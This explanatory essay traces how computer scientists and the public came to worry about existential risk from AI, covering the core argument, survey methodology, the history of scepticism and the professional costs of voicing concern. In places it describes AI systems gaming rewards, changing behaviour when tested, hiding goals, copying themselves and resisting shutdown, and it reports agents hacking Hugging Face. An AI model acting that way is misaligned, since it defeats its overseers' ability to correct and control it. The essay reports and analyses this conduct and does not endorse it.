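# How Computer Scientists and the Public Came to Worry About Existential Risk from AI

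## What is existential risk from AI, and how is worry about it measured?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Such a loss could leave everyone alive but permanently unable to decide anything important, because machines would hold the power. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about how likely these outcomes are, and pollsters have more recently begun to ask the public. To interpret the results, readers need to know the argument behind the worry and how surveys measure it.

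### The core argument

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the basic case in four steps. First, some AI systems become capable enough to endanger humanity. Second, some of these develop goals that differ from human goals. Third, some of the systems with different goals seek power to achieve them. Fourth, people end up permanently disempowered.

The case for existential risk begins with AI's growing capability. For at least a decade developers have relied on deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from data, and performance has steadily improved with more data and computing power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI systems already do much of the coding in AI engineering, so each generation could speed up work on the next. Researchers call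 the extreme version of this loop an "intelligence explosion", but the case does not require one. Joseph Carlsmith, who divides the case into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), assumes only that by 2070 developers will be able to build sufficiently powerful systems at an affordable cost and will have strong incentives to do so.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. It can arise because developers train modern AI systems, often by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing goals into them line by line. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers actually want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. A less visible problem is that training acts on what a system does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that performs perfectly in training may therefore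 behave quite differently in unfamiliar conditions.

A misaligned system would be a catastrophe rather than a nuisance only if it had a reason to gather power. To show that it would have one, the argument relies on "instrumental convergence", the claim that very different goals call for the same means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) considers this claim unproven in the strong form that the argument needs. A system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes would both get further with more computers and money, and neither would get anywhere after someone had switched it off. Neither would have to hate people to be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison to a person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may flood an anthill without bearing the ants any malice. The system wouldn't have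 to be conscious either, because one that plans effectively is dangerous whether or not it has inner experience.

People might not be able to shut down a dangerous AI system once they noticed the trouble. A system that planned well would foresee the attempt, and it would have reason to hide its goals for as long as people could still change them, to copy itself onto other machines, or to persuade its operators to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues conclude that people could stop a hostile or indifferent superintelligence only before it became superintelligent. In ordinary engineering, people can learn from a bridge collapse and build a better bridge, but here the first serious failure might leave nobody able to repair it.

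Every step in this argument has to hold, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith calculates the risk this way, giving each premise a rough probability. This multiplication explains much of the disagreement between intelligent people. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% chance arrives at 53% for the catastrophe, while someone who gives each step 60% arrives at just under 5%, though both think every step is more likely than not. Hadshar, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concluded that one can hardly be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

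All of this concerns loss of control. At its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government treated misuse, such as using AI to mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, as a separate risk. In such cases the system may do exactly what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. Surveys separate the two less clearly, because an engineered plague could also end humanity, and a question about "AI causing extinction" covers that case unless its wording rules it out. Present harms, such as biased hiring software or job losses, hurt people now, some of them gravely, but do not threaten the survival of the species. "AI risk" in a headline can refer to any of these.

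### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable human. Definitions vary, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may mean different things by the term. Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans as their standard, while Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked experts about AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

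High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a more demanding standard. The research project AI Impacts uses the term in surveys it has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, including *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, even if no employer had yet adopted them. Superintelligence is a higher standard still, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields.

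People in the field also share their "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that a person assigns to an existential catastrophe from AI. These figures are often not comparable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Estimates also differ in their dates and conditions. For example, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two estimates of the risk of human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown intervenes. Williams is not necessarily the more pessimistic of the two, since he might expect regulation.

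### Five kinds of attitude

Surveys can measure more than stated probabilities. Suppose an interviewer phones a 52-year-old bus driver named Ruth and asks her five questions about AI.

| Attitude | What it is | The interviewer's question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Connecting AI with human extinction without a prompt | "What dangers of AI come to mind?" | Fake videos and lost jobs |
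| Concern | Saying, when asked, that one worries about the risk | "How concerned are you that AI could end the human race?" | "Very concerned" |
| Stated probability | The chance that a person puts on the outcome | "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that this happens by 2100?" | 2% |
| Salience | How high an issue ranks among all the issues that matter to a person | "What are the most important problems facing the country?" | Rent, hospitals, crime |
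| Support for policy | Backing for a particular measure | "Should the law require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model?" | "Yes, definitely" |

Ruth can be very worried about extinction and still seldom think about it, so a journalist could truthfully report either. Even a 2% chance that everyone dies is sensible to be very concerned about. Her support for safety tests shows even less about her views on extinction, because concern about fake videos would be reason enough to want them.

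Experts' answers also depend on which aspect of worry a survey measures. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved, a high rating could mean either that a scenario was likely or that it would be disastrous. Most respondents called aligning AI with human intentions an important problem, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Surveys also need to measure familiarity separately from opinion. Field asked experts to rate how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and then compared these ratings with their opinions.

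### How questions and samples shape the answers

The interviewer's questions to Ruth differ in form as well as in subject. An open question lets the respondent supply the answer, while a closed question offers a set of answers to choose from. Only an open question can measure awareness, because a pollster who names extinction has already made the connection for the respondent. Open questions are worse at measuring concern, because they miss people like Ruth, who hold a view but think of something else first. On the same day, a large share of the public can therefore say they are "concerned" when asked a closed question, while a tiny share mention extinction when asked an open one.

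A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or order of questions. Had the interviewer asked Ruth about the end of the human race before asking about the country's problems, she might well have listed AI. Researchers can measure such effects by giving different wordings to random halves of a sample. Grace and colleagues did this by asking some researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it. Answers to the second question should not have been higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, but they were. Grace and colleagues also cite a far more extreme case from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential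 risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other rare events. Estimates that change so easily cannot be precise measurements of a settled belief, though those of people with quantitative training may vary less than those of the graduates in that experiment.

Then there is the matter of who answers. Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Its size depends on two quantities:

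error in the average = share who did not answer × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not)

Suppose 1,000 researchers receive a questionnaire and 150 return it, putting the risk at 20% on average. If the other 850 would have said 10%, the true average is 11.5%, and the survey overstates it by 8.5 points. If they would also have said 20%, there is no error. A low response rate therefore allows for a large error without proving that one exists, and nobody has the missing answers to check. Survey designers try to keep the difference between those who respond and those who don't small. Grace and colleagues described their survey only vaguely in the invitations, so that strong feelings about AI would not decide who took part, and offered participants $50.

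None of this corrects for the absence of people who were never invited. AI Impacts researchers suspect that their latest survey under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general models. They now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list of invitees. The problem is worse when participants select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate ten times that of surveyed AI researchers, although differences in wording, answer format and date probably contributed to the gap.

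Even a perfect sample can be summarised in different ways. If five researchers put the risk at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 84%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean, their sum divided by five, is 20%. Four of the five answers are far below the mean, most of which comes from one very worried person. If she lowered her estimate from 84 to 14%, the mean would drop to 6% and the median would not change. If instead the person in the middle went from 5 to 10%, the median would double while the mean rose only from 20 to 21%. Estimates of extinction risk tend to include many small answers and a few very large ones, so writers can quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to reassure them. It also helps to know what share of respondents gave an answer at or above some threshold. In this example, two of the five put the risk at 10% or more.

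### The change to be explained

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that some people were concerned about superintelligent AI, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. In May 2023 many of the best-known scientists in the field signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic warned of human extinction, and Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that leading figures in AI had publicly backed the warning. Pollsters now also ask the general public about the risk.

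## Why did most computer scientists dismiss the risk for so long?

Some founders of computing were among the first to warn that machines might escape human control. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out what computers can and cannot calculate, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about the danger, quotes Turing's conclusion: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

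Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) that a learning machine can act in ways its maker did not foresee, and faster than its maker can follow. He described programs that learned checkers from their own past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had written them. He also imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises production. Its owner could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Researchers today would call this factory misaligned. Wiener wrote that anyone who cannot interfere with a machine after starting it had better be sure that its purpose is the one he really wants.

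I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the idea of runaway improvement. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that so few people made this point outside science fiction. Yet according to the technology site Gizmodo, he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

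In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a wide readership with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*. He named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to the human species. He traced his alarm to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998.

Little research followed from these early warnings. As late as 2009, more than four decades after Good's paper, some leading AI researchers were still recommending work to define "intelligence explosion" properly. Part of the reason was that researchers had no uncontrollable machine to study. Wiener's best examples were programs that played checkers well and chess like a fair amateur.

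### The field's verdict

The recommendation to define the term came from a panel of prominent researchers. The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, convened the panel in 2008 to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the safety of altering genes.

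The two chairs published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It described the panel as "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One of its groups suggested that scientists tell the public about the "low likelihood" of such outcomes and explain why they felt comfortable.

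The chairs' wording placed the worry outside the profession, although Turing, Wiener and Good were neither futurists nor novelists by trade. The chairs reported no vote or probabilities, so we can't tell how many members disagreed. Their reason for calm was that the biologists of 1975 had faced urgent, fast-moving developments, while AI scientists openly called their own field's pace somewhat disappointing. The panel still wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, so its members thought there was something to study.

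Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and by early 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told Splinter, in an interview titled *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might become a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. According to Fortune (2016), he repeated the comparison at a conference the next year and added that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

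Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had served on the AAAI panel, surveyed AI researchers about superintelligence. In March 2016 AAAI sent his anonymous poll to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll's only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, with a quoted definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. *MIT Technology Review* published Etzioni's article about the results under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

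In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained that the poll could not support that headline. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. He counted "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon and took it to mean that the respondent saw no threat. Russell, who had prominently warned of the risk, had given that answer himself. He and Dafoe noted that the same replies could have been reported under the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

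Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. By their account, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is better evidence than Etzioni's because Bostrom asked about harm, but the figure also covers outcomes other than extinction. A respondent who expected mass unemployment could have chosen "on balance bad". In his response, Etzioni defended his data as unique and said that time would tell.

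Three-quarters of those who replied to Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence eventually, though most of them thought it was distant. Those who ruled it out for the next ten years were right, since Rendall and colleagues still call superintelligence a theoretical possibility in 2026. But researchers who are calm because the danger is distant have reason to worry once it seems closer, unlike those who think it impossible.

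### The arguments and the replies

The usual reply to the argument that advanced AI is far off is that making it safe will take time too. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reviewed about three dozen objections to worrying about AI. He argues that people may need longer to make a superintelligence safe than to build one, in which case a few extra decades would give them a chance to prepare. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but still called for safety work to start, on the grounds that the work would take several decades. Dafoe and Russell compared the risk to climate change, which nobody ignores merely because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

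Experts can also be wrong when they say confidently that a technology is far off. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Dafoe and Russell recount that Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. One case picked with hindsight cannot show that experts usually err in this direction, but the argument requires only that they sometimes do.

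Ng's other claim, that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem, was harder to answer in 2015. Yampolskiy points to the many papers that safety researchers have published. These show that people were working on the problem, but not that their work would help with machines that did not yet exist. Later events have weakened both parts of the Mars comparison. According to Rendall and colleagues, estimates of the time left until AGI arrives have fallen quickly, and many people now expect it within a decade. Researchers also now have systems to experiment on, and have found, for example, that the most capable ones can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour to suit it.

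Many sceptics held that even a very intelligent machine would not want to dominate anyone. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni as saying that the dystopian picture of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy. A chess program can beat any human, but it can only choose moves. In a social media post that Yampolskiy quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that humans evolved a desire to control resources and influence others because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build that desire into machines. He also mocks the idea of a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch coffee, because its makers would have to be brilliant enough to build it yet careless enough to leave out obvious safeguards.

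The standard reply to LeCun's point about evolution is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an inborn desire for power. Dafoe and Russell therefore see the danger in the objective people give to a machine more intelligent than themselves. In response to Etzioni's distinction, Yampolskiy argues that the line between a tool and an independent agent is blurred, and that a tool gradually becomes an agent as it gains abilities.

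Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, but the difference is reassuring only while developers keep the two separate, and companies now deliberately give AI systems autonomy. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reports that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents working together on a single mathematical problem in 2026.

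Recent evidence has also weakened the case for LeCun's confidence in obvious safeguards. Rendall and colleagues report that AI systems have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them in order to obtain a reward. They also cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, built by some of the field's most talented engineers, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But breaking a rule to obtain a reward is far from seeking lasting power over people, and nobody has proved the strong form of instrumental convergence that would connect the two. LeCun's main argument therefore still stands, though few people rely on it as heavily as he does. Field reported in 2025 that he considers the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI to be effectively zero.

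People have proposed the off switch for as long as they have worried about thinking machines. In 1951, Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). Wiener pointed out that to stop a machine in time, a person has to know that something is going wrong, and with a fast machine "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his bottle factory example, the owner is ruined even though the machines never resist him.

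A machine that resisted being shut down would be much harder to stop. Yampolskiy compares it to a computer virus, which is already hard to remove even though it is far less capable than a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence could hack into critical systems and use them as a bargaining chip. None of this applies to a program that cannot copy itself or foresee a shutdown. The off switch therefore remains a good answer for much of the software in use today, but it stops being one at some unknown level of ability.

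Among specialists, the most persistent doubt has been about whether current methods can produce human-level AI. In his 2015 interview, Ng said that translation programs had processed more parallel Chinese and English text than any human could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Many AI researchers still held a similar view ten years later. Brookings, an American think tank, cites a March 2025 AAAI report in which 76% of 475 researchers considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The weaknesses AAAI listed include long-term planning, memory and the ability to keep learning.

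This judgement concerns only one route to AGI. It leaves open whether researchers will soon find another, and whether a system that falls short of general intelligence could still do great harm. Russell objects to taking any comfort from expecting AI researchers to fail. Yampolskiy quotes his comparison of them to a bus driver who steers towards a cliff as hard as he can and assures his passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on the doubt, though the doubt may still be correct.

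Klainerman updated the technical doubt in October 2026. He describes OpenAI's announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and accepts that many recent mathematical results from AI systems are correct. In 1960 Wiener rejected the belief that a machine can do only what people already know how to order it to do, and these results make that belief look very weak.

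But Klainerman argues that an intelligence explosion requires something different. Existing systems can improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for instance, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. People still direct the process, and no one has demonstrated self-improvement that continues without them. Klainerman also asks what score a machine could have maximised to discover calculus or the theory of evolution, since training needs a measure of success and these discoveries changed what counted as success. Believers in an intelligence explosion have yet to answer him, though the basic case for existential risk does not depend on an answer.

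Some researchers objected to public discussion of the danger, whatever its size. Yampolskiy reports that they feared it would reduce funding, invite regulation or bring on another "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest. Senior researchers with these concerns contacted people who had published a paper on deliberately malevolent AI. Etzioni complained, more mildly, that predictions of doom often ignore benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down has not forgotten the benefits of cheap electricity, and they cited Chernobyl as a reason to let such engineers speak.

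The AI winter that computer scientists feared did not follow the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Klainerman describes companies still racing three years later. The fear of regulation was more realistic. After Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon gave his warning in September 2026, politicians began to talk about aggressive federal oversight, though people who think the field needs oversight may not consider that a harm.

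### The habits of a discipline

Researchers feared another AI winter because funding had collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after they promised more than they could deliver. They came to see modest claims as a sign of seriousness. This helped to discredit warnings as well as hype, because anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity is also claiming that AI will work extremely well. The AAAI panel's interim report reflects the same preference for modest claims. The panel's members wanted to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", such as privacy and software that can explain its reasoning.

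Another obstacle was that the people who campaigned on the subject after 2000 mostly came from outside computer science. Turing, Wiener and Good had given their warnings and moved on to other work. Bostrom was a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was a self-taught writer who published much of his work online. Even Muehlhauser's timeline of the early warnings appeared on Less Wrong, a discussion forum. When Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates joined in, Marginal Revolution remarked that none of them was an AI researcher. Rahtz (2017), a newcomer to the field, recalled in *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* that he had felt only excitement when he took up AI, and that economists, philosophers and the mass media had made him uneasy.

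Computer scientists thus had an ordinary professional reason to discount the warnings, though some also ridiculed the people who gave them. Yampolskiy, himself a computer scientist, replies that building AI and studying its safety are different skills. He writes that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. He also suspects that careers and funding make it hard for AI developers to accept that their product may be unsafe.

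Yampolskiy is a better guide to the sceptics' arguments than to their motives. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yampolskiy compares some of his opponents to climate change deniers. He defines denial as contradicting a scientific consensus, but he finds that consensus mainly in the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are already worried. When sceptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that scientists do not settle facts by voting, but this objection applies equally to the agreement among safety researchers.

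AAAI itself eventually made the subject part of the profession's own discussions. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the association published a report on the future of the field in March 2025 and held video discussions of selected chapters. The first discussion, on the development of AGI, included Russell and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009.

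## What did it cost researchers to voice concern?

While most of the field dismissed the risk of extinction, researchers who said they took it seriously risked ridicule from colleagues and commentators, the loss of their peers' respect for their judgement, and being denied jobs and grants by universities and funders. An employer could also use a contract to threaten a financial penalty. There are written records of ridicule and contracts, but researchers' own recollections are almost the only evidence of lost respect and damaged careers, and hardly anyone has tried to measure either.

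### Ridicule

The best-documented case of ridicule is the Luddite Award, an annual mock prize from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. It was named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In December ITIF (2015) published a list of ten nominees and invited the public to vote for the worst. The list included "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", and states that had outlawed red light cameras. A month later ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote.

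ITIF singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, though its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither was personally a Luddite. He complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frighten policymakers and the public, which erodes support for AI research. Some AI researchers also feared that such scenarios would hurt funding. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on an Association for Computing Machinery blog, called ITIF's awards "dumb".

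ITIF's own announcement proves that the mockery took place, but not that it hurt anyone. Musk and Hawking could safely ignore it. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic that winter had more reason to care how a respectable institution regarded the subject, but the announcement mentions no such student.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, met a different reaction from his colleagues. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he criticised a report that had dismissed superhuman AI without argument or evidence. He suspected that the main reason for the dismissal was "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack. Russell knew his colleagues' writing first-hand but was guessing at their motives.

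### Standing among colleagues

David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction was "a taboo topic" and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. In 2012 he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks and concluded that this approach might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, hoping that the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but he said he found that "nobody was really thinking about it".

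In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that AI researchers often dismissed Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". By contrast, he says, nobody could question the academic credentials of Russell, who by his account began speaking out in 2013. Air Mail's *The View from Here* dates Russell's warnings to the 1990s and adds that "no one much listened". If both accounts are right, Krueger missed the earlier warnings even though he was a student looking for them.

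Being ignored is milder than being shunned. Krueger's two observations support different explanations of why researchers were silent. A taboo keeps people from saying what they think, but if hardly anyone was thinking about extinction, there was little for a taboo to suppress. Both explanations may have been true, since few people come to think about a subject that nobody respectable discusses.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that accepting the danger was painful because people want to think of themselves as good, and he had built his identity on the belief that his research benefited humanity. When he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on keeping AI under human control, he understood the argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for himself and his career. He went on feeling good about his work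 while "somehow looking the other way". The capability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 later changed his mind. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to learning, after a life of seemingly acting well, that one had been building a bomb.

Bengio is an unusually credible witness because he admits to a failing of his own rather than presenting himself as a victim whom others silenced. His account also shows that a researcher can avoid the subject without any fear of colleagues. He adds that people on all sides of the debate, himself included, are prone to such biases, so his experience does not prove that every sceptic is avoiding the subject.

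### Jobs and grants

Krueger testified that researchers feared for their careers, not that they had lost them. His own career prospered. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview from his time as an assistant professor at Cambridge, describes a research group with seven doctoral students that worked on aligning deep learning systems. Russell and Bengio also remained among the most prominent academics in the field.

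Hinton did give up a job, though by choice rather than as a punishment. He resigned from Google in May 2023 so that, he explained, he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He was 75 by then, and he said that Google had acted responsibly.

OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 is closer to a punishment, but the two sides dispute the reason. He said the company told him that a major factor was a memo he had sent to its board, which warned that its security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising concerns and accused him of leaking information. Even by his own account, he was punished for warning about theft and taking that warning to the board, rather than for warning about extinction.

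Funding was also available to people who worried about AI. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial, and even Atkinson acknowledged in the Luddite announcement that few people had invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy granted about $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley under Russell. Much of the later funding came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the movement as increasingly focused on AI.

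By the late 2010s, a young researcher could build a career on concern about AI. Krueger could still be right, because a donor can fund work that a hiring committee looks down on. But the available funding makes it hard to argue that voicing concern generally ended careers, at least for researchers who knew where to find it.

### How a common view can stay hidden

A taboo can outlast the opinions that created it. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view, but each wrongly believes that few others do. Suppose that 40 of the 100 researchers in a department think AI could cause a catastrophe. Five say so regardless of what anyone thinks, but the other 35 would speak up only if they believed that at least 20 colleagues agreed.

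Each of the 35 hears five colleagues voice worry, concludes that only about five are worried, and stays quiet because that is too few. Each person's silence then misleads the other 34 in the same way. Nobody has lied or forbidden anything. Each knows that their own silence hides a worry but mistakes everyone else's silence for calm.

An anonymous poll would end the silence. Once the department learned that 40 people were worried, all 35 would have the support they needed to speak. A joint statement can do the same, because the signatories go public together and nobody has to go first. But if the 35 would speak only when at least half the department agreed with them, the poll would change nothing, because they really are in the minority and their silence doesn't depend on a mistake about their colleagues' opinions.

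A survey has to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think to tell the two situations apart. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in this way in May and June 2022. Anyone in the field could respond, but the analysis covers only the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that criterion.

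Respondents answered each statement with "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree", or declined to take a side. They then guessed what share of the qualifying researchers would agree, choosing among five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. In the version they published in 2023, Michael and colleagues compared the average guess with the actual share, using the midpoint of each range and leaving out people who took no side.

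| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
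| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |

In 2022, 36% of NLP researchers surveyed considered an AI catastrophe plausible, and respondents' average guess of that share was almost exactly right. Pluralistic ignorance would have produced a much lower guess. The method can detect such errors, since respondents misjudged their colleagues on many other subjects. They underestimated support for drawing on neighbouring sciences by 29 points, overestimated faith in scaling by 30, and underestimated how many colleagues expected AI to transform society.

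The average guess can be accurate even when individual guesses are not. Guesses of 10% and 70%, for example, average 40%, which is close to the true figure, though each guess is far from it. Across the survey, respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses missed by an average of 20.9 percentage points, somewhat more than those who were only "slightly confident". Worried researchers who guessed too low would be the most likely to keep quiet, and the average doesn't show how many of them there were.

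The sample may also be unrepresentative. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and Twitter was the most common way respondents had heard of the survey. If worried researchers were also more likely to answer, the true share was below 36% and researchers were overestimating how common concern was in their field. But some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war. The statement also covers catastrophes short of extinction. The survey came a decade after Krueger took Hinton's course, so it cannot rule out that researchers misjudged one another in 2012.

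The 2022 results, though, better fit a department where worried researchers are a real minority than one where they misjudge their colleagues' views. A researcher who knew that two-thirds of the field rejected the idea could reasonably expect to meet sceptics on a hiring committee. Michael and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an early-career researcher who avoids an important topic because the community does not seem to value it.

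Interviews from the same year suggest a simpler reason for some of the silence. Many researchers, it seems, had never heard the argument for worrying, so they had no worry to hide. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented the argument that misalignment would make highly intelligent systems dangerous, and 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, including 30 who had not heard of alignment.

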